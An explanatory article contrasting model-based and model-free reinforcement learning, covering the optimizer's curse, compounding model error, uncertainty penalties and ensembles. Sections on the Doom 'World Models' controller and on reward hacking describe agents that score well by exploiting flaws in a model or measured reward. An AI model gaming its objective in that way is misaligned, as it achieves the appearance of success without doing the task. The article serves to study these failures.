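# Model-Based and Model-Free Learning: How Each Goes Wrong and When to Use Which

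## What are model-based and model-free learning?

Model-based and model-free learning are two ways an agent can learn from experience what to do. An agent is anything that chooses actions and receives results, such as an animal, a person or a program. A model-based learner builds a model of how its surroundings work and chooses by working out what each action would lead to. A model-free learner builds no such model, but tracks how much reward its actions have brought and repeats those that have brought the most. The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents that learn from reward. Since the 2000s, psychologists and neuroscientists have also used them to describe planning and habit in animals and people.

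Reward is a signal of how good the learner's latest result was, such as food for a hungry rat or points in a game. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. Value is the total future reward that the learner expects from a situation or an action. Buying a season ticket, for example, has a low immediate reward but a high value, because later journeys are cheaper. A world model, or "model" for short, is a representation that predicts what will follow from each action. A complete model includes how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another and how much reward each situation brings.

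Both kinds of learner usually choose actions by their value. The model-based learner computes values from its model when it chooses, while the model-free learner looks up values it has stored from past results.

### One commute, two learners

Suppose a commuter can cross a river by bridge or tunnel. Each bridge trip earns 10 points and each tunnel trip earns 6, where points measure whatever the commuter cares about, such as time saved.

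A model-based commuter, or planner, knows that the bridge is open, that it leads to the office, and that arriving by that route is worth 10. It makes the same calculation for the tunnel, gets 6, and takes the bridge. A model-free commuter has only two stored numbers, one for each route. After every trip it corrects the number for the route it took:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the stored value, r is the reward just received, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one trip moves the value. The difference r − Q is the reward prediction error, which is the reward the commuter got minus the reward it expected. With α = 0.2 and a starting value of zero, the first trip over the bridge raises the bridge's value to 2, the second to 3.6 and the third to 4.88. After ten trips it is about 8.9, and with enough trips it settles at 10, where the error is zero and learning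 stops. The tunnel's value settles at 6 in the same way, if the commuter tries the tunnel often enough.

Now suppose the bridge closes, so a trip that way gives a reward of 0. The planner hears the news on the radio, changes one entry in its model and takes the tunnel that morning. The model-free commuter may hear the same broadcast, but the rule above can't use it, so the commuter still drives to the bridge.

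| Trip | Bridge value before | Reward | Prediction error | Bridge value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | −8 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 0 | −6.4 | 5.12 |

The bridge's value doesn't fall below the tunnel's 6 until the fourth morning. By then the commuter has wasted three trips and earned 18 fewer points than by switching at once. A higher learning rate would shorten the delay. With α = 0.5, the value would drop to 5 after one bad trip, but the commuter would then also abandon a good bridge after one breakdown.

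The planner's advantage depends on the news being true. If the radio wrongly reports that the bridge is closed, a planner that believes it takes the tunnel and earns 6 points a trip instead of 10. It never discovers the error, because it no longer takes the bridge. The model-free commuter keeps taking the bridge and loses nothing. When the report is true, the model-free commuter loses 18 points in total by ignoring it. The planner's loss from a false report reaches 20 points by the fifth trip and keeps growing by 4 points a trip.

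The example does not simply favour either method. The planner loses 4 points per trip indefinitely only if it treats the report as certain and never considers checking. A planner that assigned a probability to the closure would keep using the bridge until that probability passed 40 per cent, when the bridge's expected reward falls below 6. It could also calculate whether a test crossing is worthwhile. With twenty trips ahead and a 90 per cent chance that the bridge is closed, one trial crossing risks 6 points for a possible gain of 80. The expected gain is 2.6 points, so the planner has good reason to check even when it is nearly sure the bridge is closed.

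Model-free learners can get stuck too. Suppose the closure was real and the bridge later reopens. The model-free commuter's stored value for the bridge is still 5.12, below the tunnel's reward of 6, and trips through the tunnel will never raise it. The commuter therefore keeps taking the tunnel and loses 4 points a trip, while a planner who hears of the reopening goes back to the bridge the next day. Both commuters lack exploration, which means occasionally trying an option that looks worse to learn whether it still is.

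### From puzzle boxes to equations

The idea of model-free learning has its roots in the psychology of animal learning. In *Animal Intelligence*, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1911) proposed the law of effect. Under this law, when an animal responds to a situation in several ways, the responses accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become "more firmly connected with the situation", so the animal is more likely to repeat them. Discomfort weakens the connection. Thorndike added a law of exercise, under which repetition alone also strengthens a response. He thought these two laws explained all learning, even reasoning. A child learns to talk, in his view, because it babbles by instinct and its companions reward the sounds they accept as words.

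Timing mattered a great deal in this theory. Thorndike described four boxes in which turning a button would open the door, giving a cat freedom and food, after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. He wrote that the cat would learn to escape fastest from the one-second box and would almost certainly never learn to escape from the five-hundred-second box. He added that attention also mattered, so a cat that happens to push the button with its nose while clawing at an opening learns less from its success. Under this law, an animal can learn without working out which response opened the door.

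Edward Tolman, a later American psychologist, held that animals learn more than this. According to Drummond and Niv's *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, he thought they form "cognitive maps" of what each action leads to. The two theories make different predictions about a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. If the food loses its appeal, or the lever stops delivering it, a rat with a map should press less, while a rat with only a stamped-in response should keep pressing. Experimenters turned the first case, in which the food loses its appeal, into a standard test called outcome devaluation. Some rats pressed less and others kept pressing, depending on how long they had trained.

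In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto helped to join this psychology of trial and error to the mathematics of optimal control, which engineers had developed from the 1950s for steering systems over time. One result was a way around the problem of Thorndike's slow boxes. The learner does not have to wait for the reward itself. It can learn from a change in what it expects:

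Q ← Q + α(r + V − Q)

V is the stored value of the situation the action led to. An action now gets credit for leading to a promising situation, even if the reward comes later. (Most versions shrink V slightly so that distant rewards count for less.) The full reward prediction error is therefore the reward received, plus the future reward the agent now expects, minus what it expected before.

Suppose the commuter has to choose earlier, at a junction where left leads to the bridge and right to the tunnel, with no way of turning back. Turning left brings no reward in itself, but its value has risen to 10 because it leads to the bridge. On the first day after the closure, the commuter turns left and reaches a bridge whose stored value is still 10, so the turn produces no error. The crossing does produce one, which lowers the bridge's value to 8. On the second day, the turn leads to a place worth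 8, and its own value slips to 9.6. Because the loss in value moves back one step at a time, the value of turning left falls below 6 only after the seventh trip. Adding a single step between choice and result has raised the number of wasted trips from three to seven.

Drummond and Niv use the example of a road block to explain why hearing about a closure cannot speed up model-free learning. A model-free learner stores the sum of the rewards it expects, but not the individual rewards that went into it. If the stored value of "turn left" is 10, that number does not show that the route crosses a bridge, so the learner cannot use a report about the bridge to correct it. A model keeps the rewards separate, but they have to be added up again before each decision. This is easy for a commuter with two routes, but in chess each move opens so many replies that nobody can do the full calculation.

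In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan matched the two kinds of algorithm to two kinds of behaviour that psychologists had found in rats, pairing model-free learning with Thorndike's habits and model-based learning with Tolman's maps. The match between model-free learning and Thorndike's habits is not exact. As the psychologist Eliot Hearst points out, Thorndike's animals came to "feel like" making a certain response without coming to expect anything. A satisfying result strengthens a response under the law of effect, whatever the animal expected, whereas under the Q rule a trip that earns 8 points when the commuter expected 10 lowers the value of the route, however pleasant 8 points may be. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig point out the same gap in *Habits without Values*: model-free algorithms typically choose by expected future value, which is not how researchers have traditionally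 understood habits.

### A difference of degree

A stored value predicts how much reward will come and nothing else about the future. This prediction is very narrow, but an agent that has it already holds a belief of sorts about the world, even if its learning method is called "model-free". The essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* makes this point about actor-critic learning, a standard model-free method in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, learns to estimate how well things are going. The critic is learning to predict, even though nobody trains it to foresee events.

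The simplest form of policy-gradient learning doesn't even store values. It gives every action that came before a reward a share of the credit. The essay compares this to giving a chief executive a fraction of the quarter's profits without asking whether the executive earned them. Over many trials the undeserved credit should cancel out, leaving the deserved credit, but only if similar situations recur, which is itself an assumption about the world. Programmers often add another assumption when they divide experience into episodes, such as single games, and treat each game's rewards as belonging to that game alone. When the program practises in a simulator, somebody has already built a good model of the environment, but that model is outside the learner.

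The commuter's rule assumes that any reward that arrives today results from the route taken today. Suppose the bridge charges a toll and bills for it at the end of the month. If the commuter happens to take the tunnel the day the bill arrives, the rule lowers the value of the tunnel. A planner who knows how tolls work attributes the bill to the bridge. Both are doing credit assignment, which means deciding which earlier actions are responsible for a result. The planner uses an explicit theory that may be wrong, while the model-free commuter uses a fixed convention that may be equally wrong and can't be revised even if the bill clearly states that the charge is for the bridge.

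It is therefore more accurate to place learners on a spectrum than to sort them into two categories. Learners at one end only connect situations to responses. Further along, some learners predict reward, and others also predict some of what will happen next. Those at the far end have a full model of situations, transitions and rewards. Present-day robotics covers much of this range. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum of methods from structured, model-based designs to systems that learn everything end to end. Some learned systems map sensory input directly to action, while others, which engineers now call world models, learn from images and video to predict how the environment will develop. Many working systems combine stored values with planning, and *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin,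 2025) describes the barrier between the two as blurring.

Research on people has run into the same difficulty. Drummond and Niv describe the main laboratory method, the two-step task, in a version with spaceships and aliens. A player picks one of two spaceships. Each flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet 30 per cent of the time, and an alien on the planet may then give the player treasure. Model-based and model-free players respond differently when a ship goes to the unusual planet and the player finds treasure there. A purely model-free player picks the same ship again, because that choice led to treasure. A model-based player picks the other ship, because that one usually goes to the planet where the treasure was. The task scores players on a continuous scale between these patterns. But *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, which used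 the task to study human habits, concludes that a simple dichotomy cannot explain how people behave in it. A player with a muddled model, who plans with a mistaken idea of where the ships go, may not choose as the experimenter's ideal planner would, so a low score for planning may reflect a bad model instead of no model.

### Reasoning, gut feeling and the two systems

In everyday terms, model-based learning is like thinking something through, while model-free learning is like going with one's gut. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman draws a similar distinction between System 1, which is fast, intuitive and effortless, and System 2, which is slow, analytical and effortful. A trained model-free program looks up the action its policy gives for the current situation without reflection, which Ashton and Franklin think it appropriate to equate with System 1. They liken model-based planning to System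 2.

The comparison is useful only for describing the effort of choosing. Planning takes time and working memory, and Drummond and Niv report experiments in which a second task that competed for working memory made people's choices less model-based. The comparison fails as a definition because "model-free" describes where a choice came from, not how quickly the agent makes it. The planner in the example could work out the best route once, write it on a card and follow the card every morning without thinking. Its choices would be as quick as any habit but would still rest on a model. Ashton and Franklin themselves note that both kinds of learning can end in a policy that the agent merely looks up. Conversely, a person who uses a diary to slowly average the rewards from each route over the past year, then picks the route with the higher average, is reasoning in the everyday sense but using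 a model-free method.

Ashton and Franklin also review doubts about whether the two-system theory is sound psychology. Its supporters do not agree on a single list of features for each system, or on whether System 2 operates only when System 1 runs into difficulty or alongside it all the time. Some critics think the two systems may differ in the amount of processing rather than in kind. Ashton and Franklin therefore warn that a program gains no scientific support from psychology by having two such systems. The distinction between model-based and model-free learning does not need that support, since anyone who can inspect a program can check whether it contains a component that predicts the consequences of actions. In people and animals, researchers have to infer the answer from behaviour and from the brain.

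Model-based and model-free algorithms are both rational ways to estimate expected future reward. Their errors differ because they draw on different evidence. Drummond and Niv reject the everyday ranking of reason above impulse.

### The common claim

According to a popular view of those errors, model-based learners deceive themselves, while model-free learners are hard to deceive but become superstitious. Self-deception here covers two faults, overconfidence and wishful thinking. Overconfidence is expecting better results, or feeling more certain of them, than the evidence warrants. Wishful thinking is believing something more strongly because it would be good if it were true. Superstition is behaviour kept up by a reward that it does not cause. An example is a commuter who wore a green tie on a day of unusually light traffic and has worn it ever since.

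The story of the false broadcast gives this claim only limited support. The planner lost 4 points a trip because someone else misinformed it, and it reasoned correctly from what it had heard. For the claim to hold, planning must produce false hopes even when no one lies to the planner. The model-free commuter avoided this loss only because the deception came as words. It learns only from rewards, so a deceiver who could tamper with the rewards could mislead it too. The second half of the claim has an older source in Thorndike's law. Under that law, closeness in time is largely enough to connect a response with a satisfying result, so an animal can learn responses that did nothing to cause the result.

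Wishful thinking is the hardest of these faults to attribute to just one kind of learning. A planner needs accurate predictions, and training a model only to predict well does not reward it for favouring good news. The essay *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* speculates that people come to believe comfortable falsehoods anyway because the parts of the brain that form beliefs may respond partly to reward, so that a pleasant conclusion gets reinforced much as a successful action does. If this is right, the self-deception commonly blamed on planning comes from reward-driven learning inside the planner's model.

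## Why does planning with an imperfect model lead to overconfidence?

A planner can become overconfident by estimating the value of several plans and choosing the one with the highest estimate, because a plan is more likely to rank first if the planner has overestimated its value. This can happen even without misleading information or wishful thinking. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name.

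### Picking the best-looking plan

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, a planner chooses among three plans, each with a true value of 0. Its estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall within 1 point of the true value. Usually at least one estimate is above zero, and the planner picks the plan with the highest. The chosen plan's estimated value is 0.85 on average, but its true value is still 0. Smith and Winkler call this gap the expected disappointment. It rises to about 1.54 with 10 plans and about 2.51 with 100. Considering more plans therefore makes this planner more overconfident, even though its individual estimates are no worse.

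The effect occurs even when the plans differ in true value, and it does not depend on the exact shape of the errors. The chosen plan, C, has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best plan, B, because the planner chose C. B's estimate equals its true value on average, because the estimates are unbiased, and B's true value is at least as high as C's, because B is the best plan. So on average C's estimate is at least as high as C's true value. The two averages are equal only if errors never change which plan has the highest estimate.

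The size of the disappointment depends on how far apart the plans' true values are. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the figures below for three plans with evenly spaced true values and the same errors as before. The original paper greatly understated the disappointment for plans of unequal value because of a simulation error.

| Distance between true values | Chance of choosing the best plan | Expected disappointment |
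|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The disappointment is largest when the plans are nearly equal, which is also when choosing the wrong one does the least harm. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, makes the related point that the curse is over-optimism about the result, not bad decisions. If the only options are three worthless plans, the planner loses nothing by choosing the one that looks best. But if it also has a safe option that it knows is worth 0.5, the best-looking plan will seem better than that about two times in three, and each time the planner will lose half a point. Building contractors face a similar problem called the winner's curse, in which the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs.

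The same post considers plans that contain further choices. Suppose the planner expects to face one of many possible situations, each with two options that are truly worth 0. If it assumes that it will take the better-looking option each time, it will overestimate the value of each situation by about 0.56 on average. Averaging over a thousand situations does not remove this bias, because the expected error is positive in each one. If the planner makes ten such choices in a row, the overestimates add up to about 5.6.

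A model-free learner also becomes overconfident when it picks the highest of several noisy stored values. But a model lets an agent evaluate thousands of plans it has never tried, and this overconfidence grows with the number of plans.

### Shrinking the estimates

The standard correction is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, which is what the planner believed about plans of this kind before it evaluated any of them. If true values and errors both follow a bell curve, the corrected estimate is:

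corrected value = m + k(estimate − m), where k = s² / (s² + e²)

Here m is the average true value of such plans, s is the standard deviation of their true values, and e is the standard deviation of the errors. The factor k lies between 0 and 1, so the correction shrinks every estimate towards m, and it shrinks them more when the estimates are noisier.

Suppose that plans are worth 0 on average and that s and e are both 1, so k is one half. Out of ten plans, the one with the highest estimate will have an average estimate of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. Halving the estimate removes this gap on average, however many plans the planner has considered, because the halved estimate is already the best guess for every plan, including the one it picks.

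When all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them toward the average lowers the value the planner expects from its chosen plan but leaves the ranking unchanged. When some are noisier than others, shrinking can change which plan it chooses. Suppose the true values of plans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A bold plan is estimated to be worth 5, with a standard error of 3, and a familiar plan 3, with a standard error of 1. Shrinking reduces these estimates to about 1.5 and 2.4, so the planner chooses the familiar plan instead of the bold one.

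*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that this correction leaves some bias if the planner's prior differs from the true distribution. In the example with ten plans, suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 but the planner still assumes 1. It will expect 0.86 from its chosen plan and get 0.34. The planner can instead estimate a hierarchical prior from the plans themselves. If its value estimates vary more than their errors can explain, the remaining variation must come from real differences between the plans. This works if the planner has many comparable plans and knows how noisy its estimates are. A planner that uses a learned world model often doesn't know how noisy they are, because the model's errors depend on where each plan leads.

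### How errors build up over a long plan

A model that is nearly right about each step can be badly wrong about a long sequence of steps. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of predicting the wrong next state at each step. The predicted sequence has a 90 per cent chance of matching the real one after 10 steps, but only a 37 per cent chance after 100.

The simulation lemma, which the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits how wrong a plan's predicted value can be. At each step there is a small chance that the real and predicted sequences of events diverge, and after that every predicted reward may be wrong. A longer plan has more steps at which they can diverge and more rewards that a divergence can affect, so the possible error grows roughly with the square of the plan's length. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version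 of this limit that counts only errors in situations the agent would really reach. High accuracy on past data therefore gives little assurance about a new plan that leads to situations the data do not cover.

For planners that give later rewards less weight, the relevant length is the effective horizon. If each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, the effective horizon is 10 steps, and at 99 per cent it is 100 steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the model's probabilities are wrong by at most 1 percentage point, the most exact form of the lemma limits the error in a policy's value to 0.83 out of 10 at a horizon of 10. At a horizon of 100, the limit is almost 50 out of 100, so making the horizon ten times as long makes the largest possible error 60 times as large.

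Model errors that build up over the steps of a plan can make it look worse as easily as better. They lead to overconfidence when the planner searches many plans and keeps the one with the highest score, because this favors plans that the errors made look better. Longer plans increase the risk, both because their predictions are less reliable and because there are more of them to search. With two choices at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 plans.

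### An agent that trained inside its own model

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) helped to establish the term "model exploitation", which means choosing a plan that scores well only because the model is wrong about it. The experiment used a version of the video game *Doom* in which monsters throw fireballs that the player must dodge to survive. The score is the number of time steps the player lasts, up to 2,100.

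Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a neural network to predict what would happen next. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the predicted game. In some runs, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the predicted monsters from firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that made it fade. These movements did not have the same effects on the monsters and fireballs in the real game.

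The two researchers trained controllers at different model temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's predictions are. They then compared each controller's average score in the imagined game with its average score in the real one.

| Temperature | Imagined score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
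| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller played the imagined game almost perfectly but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. Raising the temperature added randomness that made the model's flaws harder to exploit, so the controller had to learn to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, it did better in the real game than in the imagined one. Above that, the imagined game became so erratic that the controller learned less from it.

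If Ha and Schmidhuber had chosen the temperature by imagined score alone, they would have picked the worst one, since the temperature with the highest imagined score had the lowest real score. They had to play the real game to find that 1.15 was the best.

### Why a simplified model can reverse a ranking

A planner can choose well without exact values if it ranks policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) bases its definition of exploitation on this fact. The definition compares the real world with a model of it, assuming both use the same rewards. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that A is better than B in reality but B is better than A in the model. The definition is symmetric, and it covers any pair of policies, whether or not a planner would ever consider them.

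Suppose a commuter cares only about arriving on time, which happens on 80 per cent of days by the bridge and 70 per cent by the tunnel. A model that predicts 95 per cent for the bridge and 90 per cent for the tunnel is overconfident about both routes, but a commuter who relies on it still takes the bridge. A model that predicts 74 and 76 per cent is closer to the truth about each route, but a commuter who relies on it takes the tunnel. Only the second model is exploitable by this definition, even though it is more accurate.

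The paper's main theorem applies to any set of policies that includes at least one policy together with all its slight variations, such as taking the bridge on 80, 81 or 80.5 per cent of days. On such a set, a model must either rank all policies in their correct real-world order, give them all the same value, or reverse at least one pair. A simplified model therefore can't blur only some distinctions, such as by treating two similar routes as equally good, without also ranking a worse policy above a better one.

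The proof considers small changes to a policy and compares the direction of change that improves the policy fastest in reality with the direction that improves it fastest in the model. If the two directions differ anywhere, some small change will improve the policy in reality and worsen it in the model, or the reverse, and the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. If the two directions agree throughout even a small region, the mathematical form of the value function forces the two rankings of policies to agree everywhere. The theorem also holds when the set contains only policies close to the best one, or only nearly deterministic policies.

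### How this differs from reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In 2022 Joar Skalse and three colleagues defined it as the same kind of reversal, but between two reward functions instead of two models, where policy A is better than policy B by the true reward but worse by the measured one. They proved that on sets of policies that include all slight variations of each member, any two reward functions that never conflict must rank every policy identically, unless one of them gives all policies the same value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives this result as a special case of its theorem.

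The two problems differ when an agent has only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that, in this case, some simplified reward always differs from the true one without reversing the ranking of any two policies. (The 2026 paper adds a small missing condition to their proof.) World models have no such general guarantee. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, which a designer can raise, lower or reverse freely, whereas changing a transition probability alters every later situation, and the probabilities must still add up to 1.

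This result is less worrying than it sounds because a planner cannot go wrong in the paper's counterexample. The example has two situations and three policies. One policy takes the rewarded action in both situations, another never takes it, and the third takes it in only one. Every possible world model ranks these policies in the same order, which is why no simplified model has a different but harmless ranking. It is still unknown whether there is a simple test for when a finite list of policies is safe.

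The paper also shows that for any case of model exploitation, one can construct a reward function that produces the same reversal through reward hacking. However, some cases of reward hacking can't be reproduced by an error in predicting what happens next. Suppose the true reward is for pressing a red button and the measured reward is for pressing a blue one. A policy of always pressing blue hacks the measured reward. If the reward depends only on the button pressed, and each policy presses only one button, no mistake about what happens next can change the policies' ranking.

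### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Since some reversals are almost unavoidable, the paper also asks how large they can be. It calls a model ε-exploitable if there are two policies that reality and the model rank in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for any one step, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No reversal can exceed ε as long as the effective horizon is no longer than:

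H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

If reversals of up to 1 point are acceptable and δ is 1 per cent, the safe horizon is 11 steps. If δ is 0.01 per cent, it is 101 steps. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. The formula can't be improved without further assumptions, because a pair of models constructed in the paper reaches the limit exactly.

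Most pairs of models are far below that limit. The paper's small example has three situations, a horizon of 10 steps and a maximum value of 10. In one exploitable pair of models, δ was 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66, against a theoretical limit of 8.79. In another pair, δ was only 0.64, but the largest reversal was 4.35. The size of a model's error is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it can do. Both pairs came from a computer search through random models, so they do not show how common such reversals are in practice.

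The main theorem proves only that a reversed pair exists. A planner may never compare those two policies, or may choose a third that is better than both. The extension to policies close to the best one is also less worrying, because if every policy in a set is truly within ε of the best, confusing two of them loses at most ε. The danger is a policy that is excellent in the model but poor in reality, like the controller that stopped the fireballs. Search will find such a policy if it exists, but the theorem does not show that every imperfect model has one. It also applies only to worlds with finitely many situations and actions.

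A planner also cannot calculate its safe horizon, because it would need to know the real world's probabilities to calculate δ. In addition, a single badly wrong prediction can make δ large, even if it concerns a situation the planner will never visit. Practical remedies therefore use rougher signs of where the model might be wrong.

### Short plans and frequent replanning

The simplest precaution is to plan only a few steps ahead, take the first step, see what happens and plan again. Engineers call this model predictive control. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) applies it to simulated robots. A learned policy proposes five sequences of actions, and the program adjusts each one to raise its predicted reward. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the situation the robot has actually reached.

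Because this program adjusts its plans to score well in the model, it should be vulnerable to model exploitation. Spieler and Behnke tested for this on Acrobot Swingup, in which the program must swing a two-part pendulum upright. They found only small differences between predicted and actual returns over ten test episodes for each of three training runs. They suggest that the short horizon (15 steps in this version) and constant replanning kept the errors small. The version they tested had no penalty for uncertainty, so such a penalty can't explain the result.

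This is evidence that planning with a learned model need not produce large overestimates, but it comes from one task. Spieler and Behnke did not test whether removing the replanning or lengthening the horizon would create a gap between predicted and actual results. In separate tests, longer horizons lowered scores in some environments, possibly because the model was inaccurate that far ahead. On Dog Run, a harder task with a many-jointed simulated dog, an existing planner called TD-MPC2 overestimated its results early in training and underestimated them at the end.

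Such a planner can still be useful. On eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robot problems, TD-MPC2 averaged 657 points when it planned and 367 when it used only its learned policy.

Replanning works only if the agent can still change course. A commuter who finds the bridge closed can turn round, unless the road is one-way and they have passed the last junction. Very short plans also leave out rewards that come after the plan ends. Planners often compensate by adding a learned estimate of future reward from the plan's final state, but that estimate can also be too high.

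### Asking several models

Another remedy is to train several models, called an ensemble, on different samples of the same data. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce, so disagreement is a sign of uncertainty that comes from lack of data. Real randomness, such as the roll of a die, causes a different kind of uncertainty, which remains however much data the models have.

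*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) uses this disagreement to decide when to stop an imagined run. A run ends when it enters a region where the models disagree too much, or when small uncertainties have added up past a set limit. Runs can therefore be longer in familiar regions than in unfamiliar ones.

The group used the method to train a small unicycle robot to race, using data from the robot itself instead of an engineer's simulator. After 11 minutes of real driving, the learned policy clearly outperformed a conventional controller that planned with a model. In work on safe exploration, a related method had about a hundredth as many failures as methods that only keep the expected number of failures below a set limit. The developers reported these results themselves, and they note that the safety method offers no strict guarantee.

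Disagreement can also miss errors. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that their models are flexible enough to represent the real world. If every model in the ensemble lacks the same feature, such as the effect of ice on a road, they may all agree on a wrong answer. Spieler and Behnke measured disagreement in an ensemble of value estimates on Dog Run. Its correlation with the size of the value error ranged from 0.46 to 0.68, depending on how the program chose its actions. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rose together.) Disagreement was a better guide to failure, since its correlation with the reward the program earned was between −0.80 and −0.93, meaning that reward tended to fall as disagreement rose.

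### Penalties for uncertainty

A planner can also subtract points from a plan's score when the plan passes through situations where the model's predictions are uncertain, instead of cutting the run short. Like shrinkage, this penalty adjusts the least reliable estimates the most. But shrinkage also raises estimates that are below average, which a penalty never does.

Spieler and Behnke added a penalty of this kind to two planners they had already trained, TD-MPC2 and a later variant called BMPC. The penalty depended on how much an ensemble of value estimates disagreed. They tested both planners on three sets of eight tasks. Meta-World scores are success rates, and the others are points.

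| Planner and tasks | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, DeepMind Control | 657 | 652 |
| TD-MPC2, Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| TD-MPC2, HumanoidBench | 761 | 166 |
| BMPC, DeepMind Control | 711 | 712 |
| BMPC, Meta-World | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| BMPC, HumanoidBench | 769 | 608 |

Nearly all of TD-MPC2's drop on HumanoidBench came from one task, in which a humanoid robot reaches for a target. Its score on that task fell from 5,037 to 399. BMPC's average also fell because of this task and would otherwise have risen. Each planner had only three training runs, so small differences in the table mean little. But the reaching task shows that a penalty can make a planner give up a large reward it could otherwise get.

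An agent that avoids uncertain situations collects no data there, so its model never improves where it is weakest. The commuter who believed the false report about the bridge had the same problem. For agents that learn to imitate an expert, Chen and colleagues address this problem with two policies. The main policy avoids uncertainty, while the other seeks it out, but only in situations from which the main policy could probably return to expert-like behaviour. The exploring policy controls 150 of the 500 steps in a training episode, in short bursts. They report that the agent then imitates the expert better with the same amount of real experience. After training, the agent uses only the main policy.

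### Repairing the model

The most direct way to correct a model is to collect real experience where it is wrong, but this may be expensive or dangerous. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose instead asking people which of two imagined runs is more physically realistic. The question has to be about realism. If a model wrongly lets an agent pass through the walls of a maze, someone asked which run solves the maze better may choose the one that goes through the wall, which would reinforce the error.

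The method concentrates its comparisons on situations where the models in an ensemble disagree. In tests on mazes of four sizes, the models at first predicted 84 to 88 per cent of steps correctly. After 1,600 comparisons, accuracy rose to 94 to 97 per cent, but only to 90 to 93 per cent when the same number of comparisons was spread evenly over all situations.

A program that knew the true rules of the maze made these comparisons, so the test does not show how well the method would work with human judges, who make mistakes. Training a model from scratch also took about a million comparisons to match or beat a model trained on 1,000 real steps. The maze tests measured how accurate the repaired models were, but not whether a planner could still exploit the remaining errors.

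## How do wishes get into beliefs?

In wishful thinking, the agent's belief moves towards what it wants. In the optimizer's curse, the planner's estimates are right on average, and it goes wrong only by picking the option with the highest estimate. One way to tell the two apart is to change what the agent wants while keeping the evidence the same. Suppose a commuter hears that there is a 30 per cent chance of rain and is then invited to a picnic. If the invitation makes the commuter think rain is less likely, that is wishful thinking. A commuter who suffers only from the optimizer's curse may expect too much of the picnic, but still puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent.

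### Planning by assuming success

Most planners work out how much reward each action would bring. Some programs instead assume that everything went well and infer which actions probably led there. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains the method. The programmer gives each step in the model an imaginary yes-or-no variable for whether it was "optimal". Each extra point of reward makes a yes about 2.7 times as likely. The program then assumes every answer is yes and uses the rules of probability to work out what the agent probably did. This lets programmers plan with methods that statisticians have developed for inference.

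The method works when every action has a single certain result, because the plan with the highest total reward then comes out as the most probable. It can go wrong when results depend on chance. Suppose the agent can take a sure 5 points or a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of 10 points and a 99 per cent chance of nothing. The gamble is worth 0.1 points on average. The naive version of the method, however, scores each option like this:

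score = ln(average of e^reward)

The sure option scores ln(e^5) = 5 and the gamble scores ln(0.01e^10 + 0.99) = 5.40, so the planner chooses the gamble. Since e^10 is about 22,000, even a 1 per cent chance of winning dominates the average. Levine calls the resulting values optimistic and the behaviour risk-seeking.

Assuming that the gamble turned out well also changes what the planner believes about the world, raising the probability that it won from 1 per cent to 99.6 per cent. This inference is correct, because anyone who learns that a gambler came away happy should conclude that the gambler probably won. The mistake is to use that conclusion when deciding whether to gamble. Levine describes the planner as behaving as if it could control its luck as well as its actions, with a penalty that grows as it moves the odds further from the truth. In this example, the imagined odds make the gamble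 worth 9.96 points, and the penalty for moving the odds so far is 4.56, which leaves 5.40.

The planner's optimism depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward is a tenth as large, the gamble's score is only 0.17 in the original units, and the planner takes the sure option. If every reward is ten times as large, the score is 9.54 in those units. Programmers may want a larger scale because it makes the agent concentrate on reward instead of varying its actions, but in the naive method it also makes the agent more deluded.

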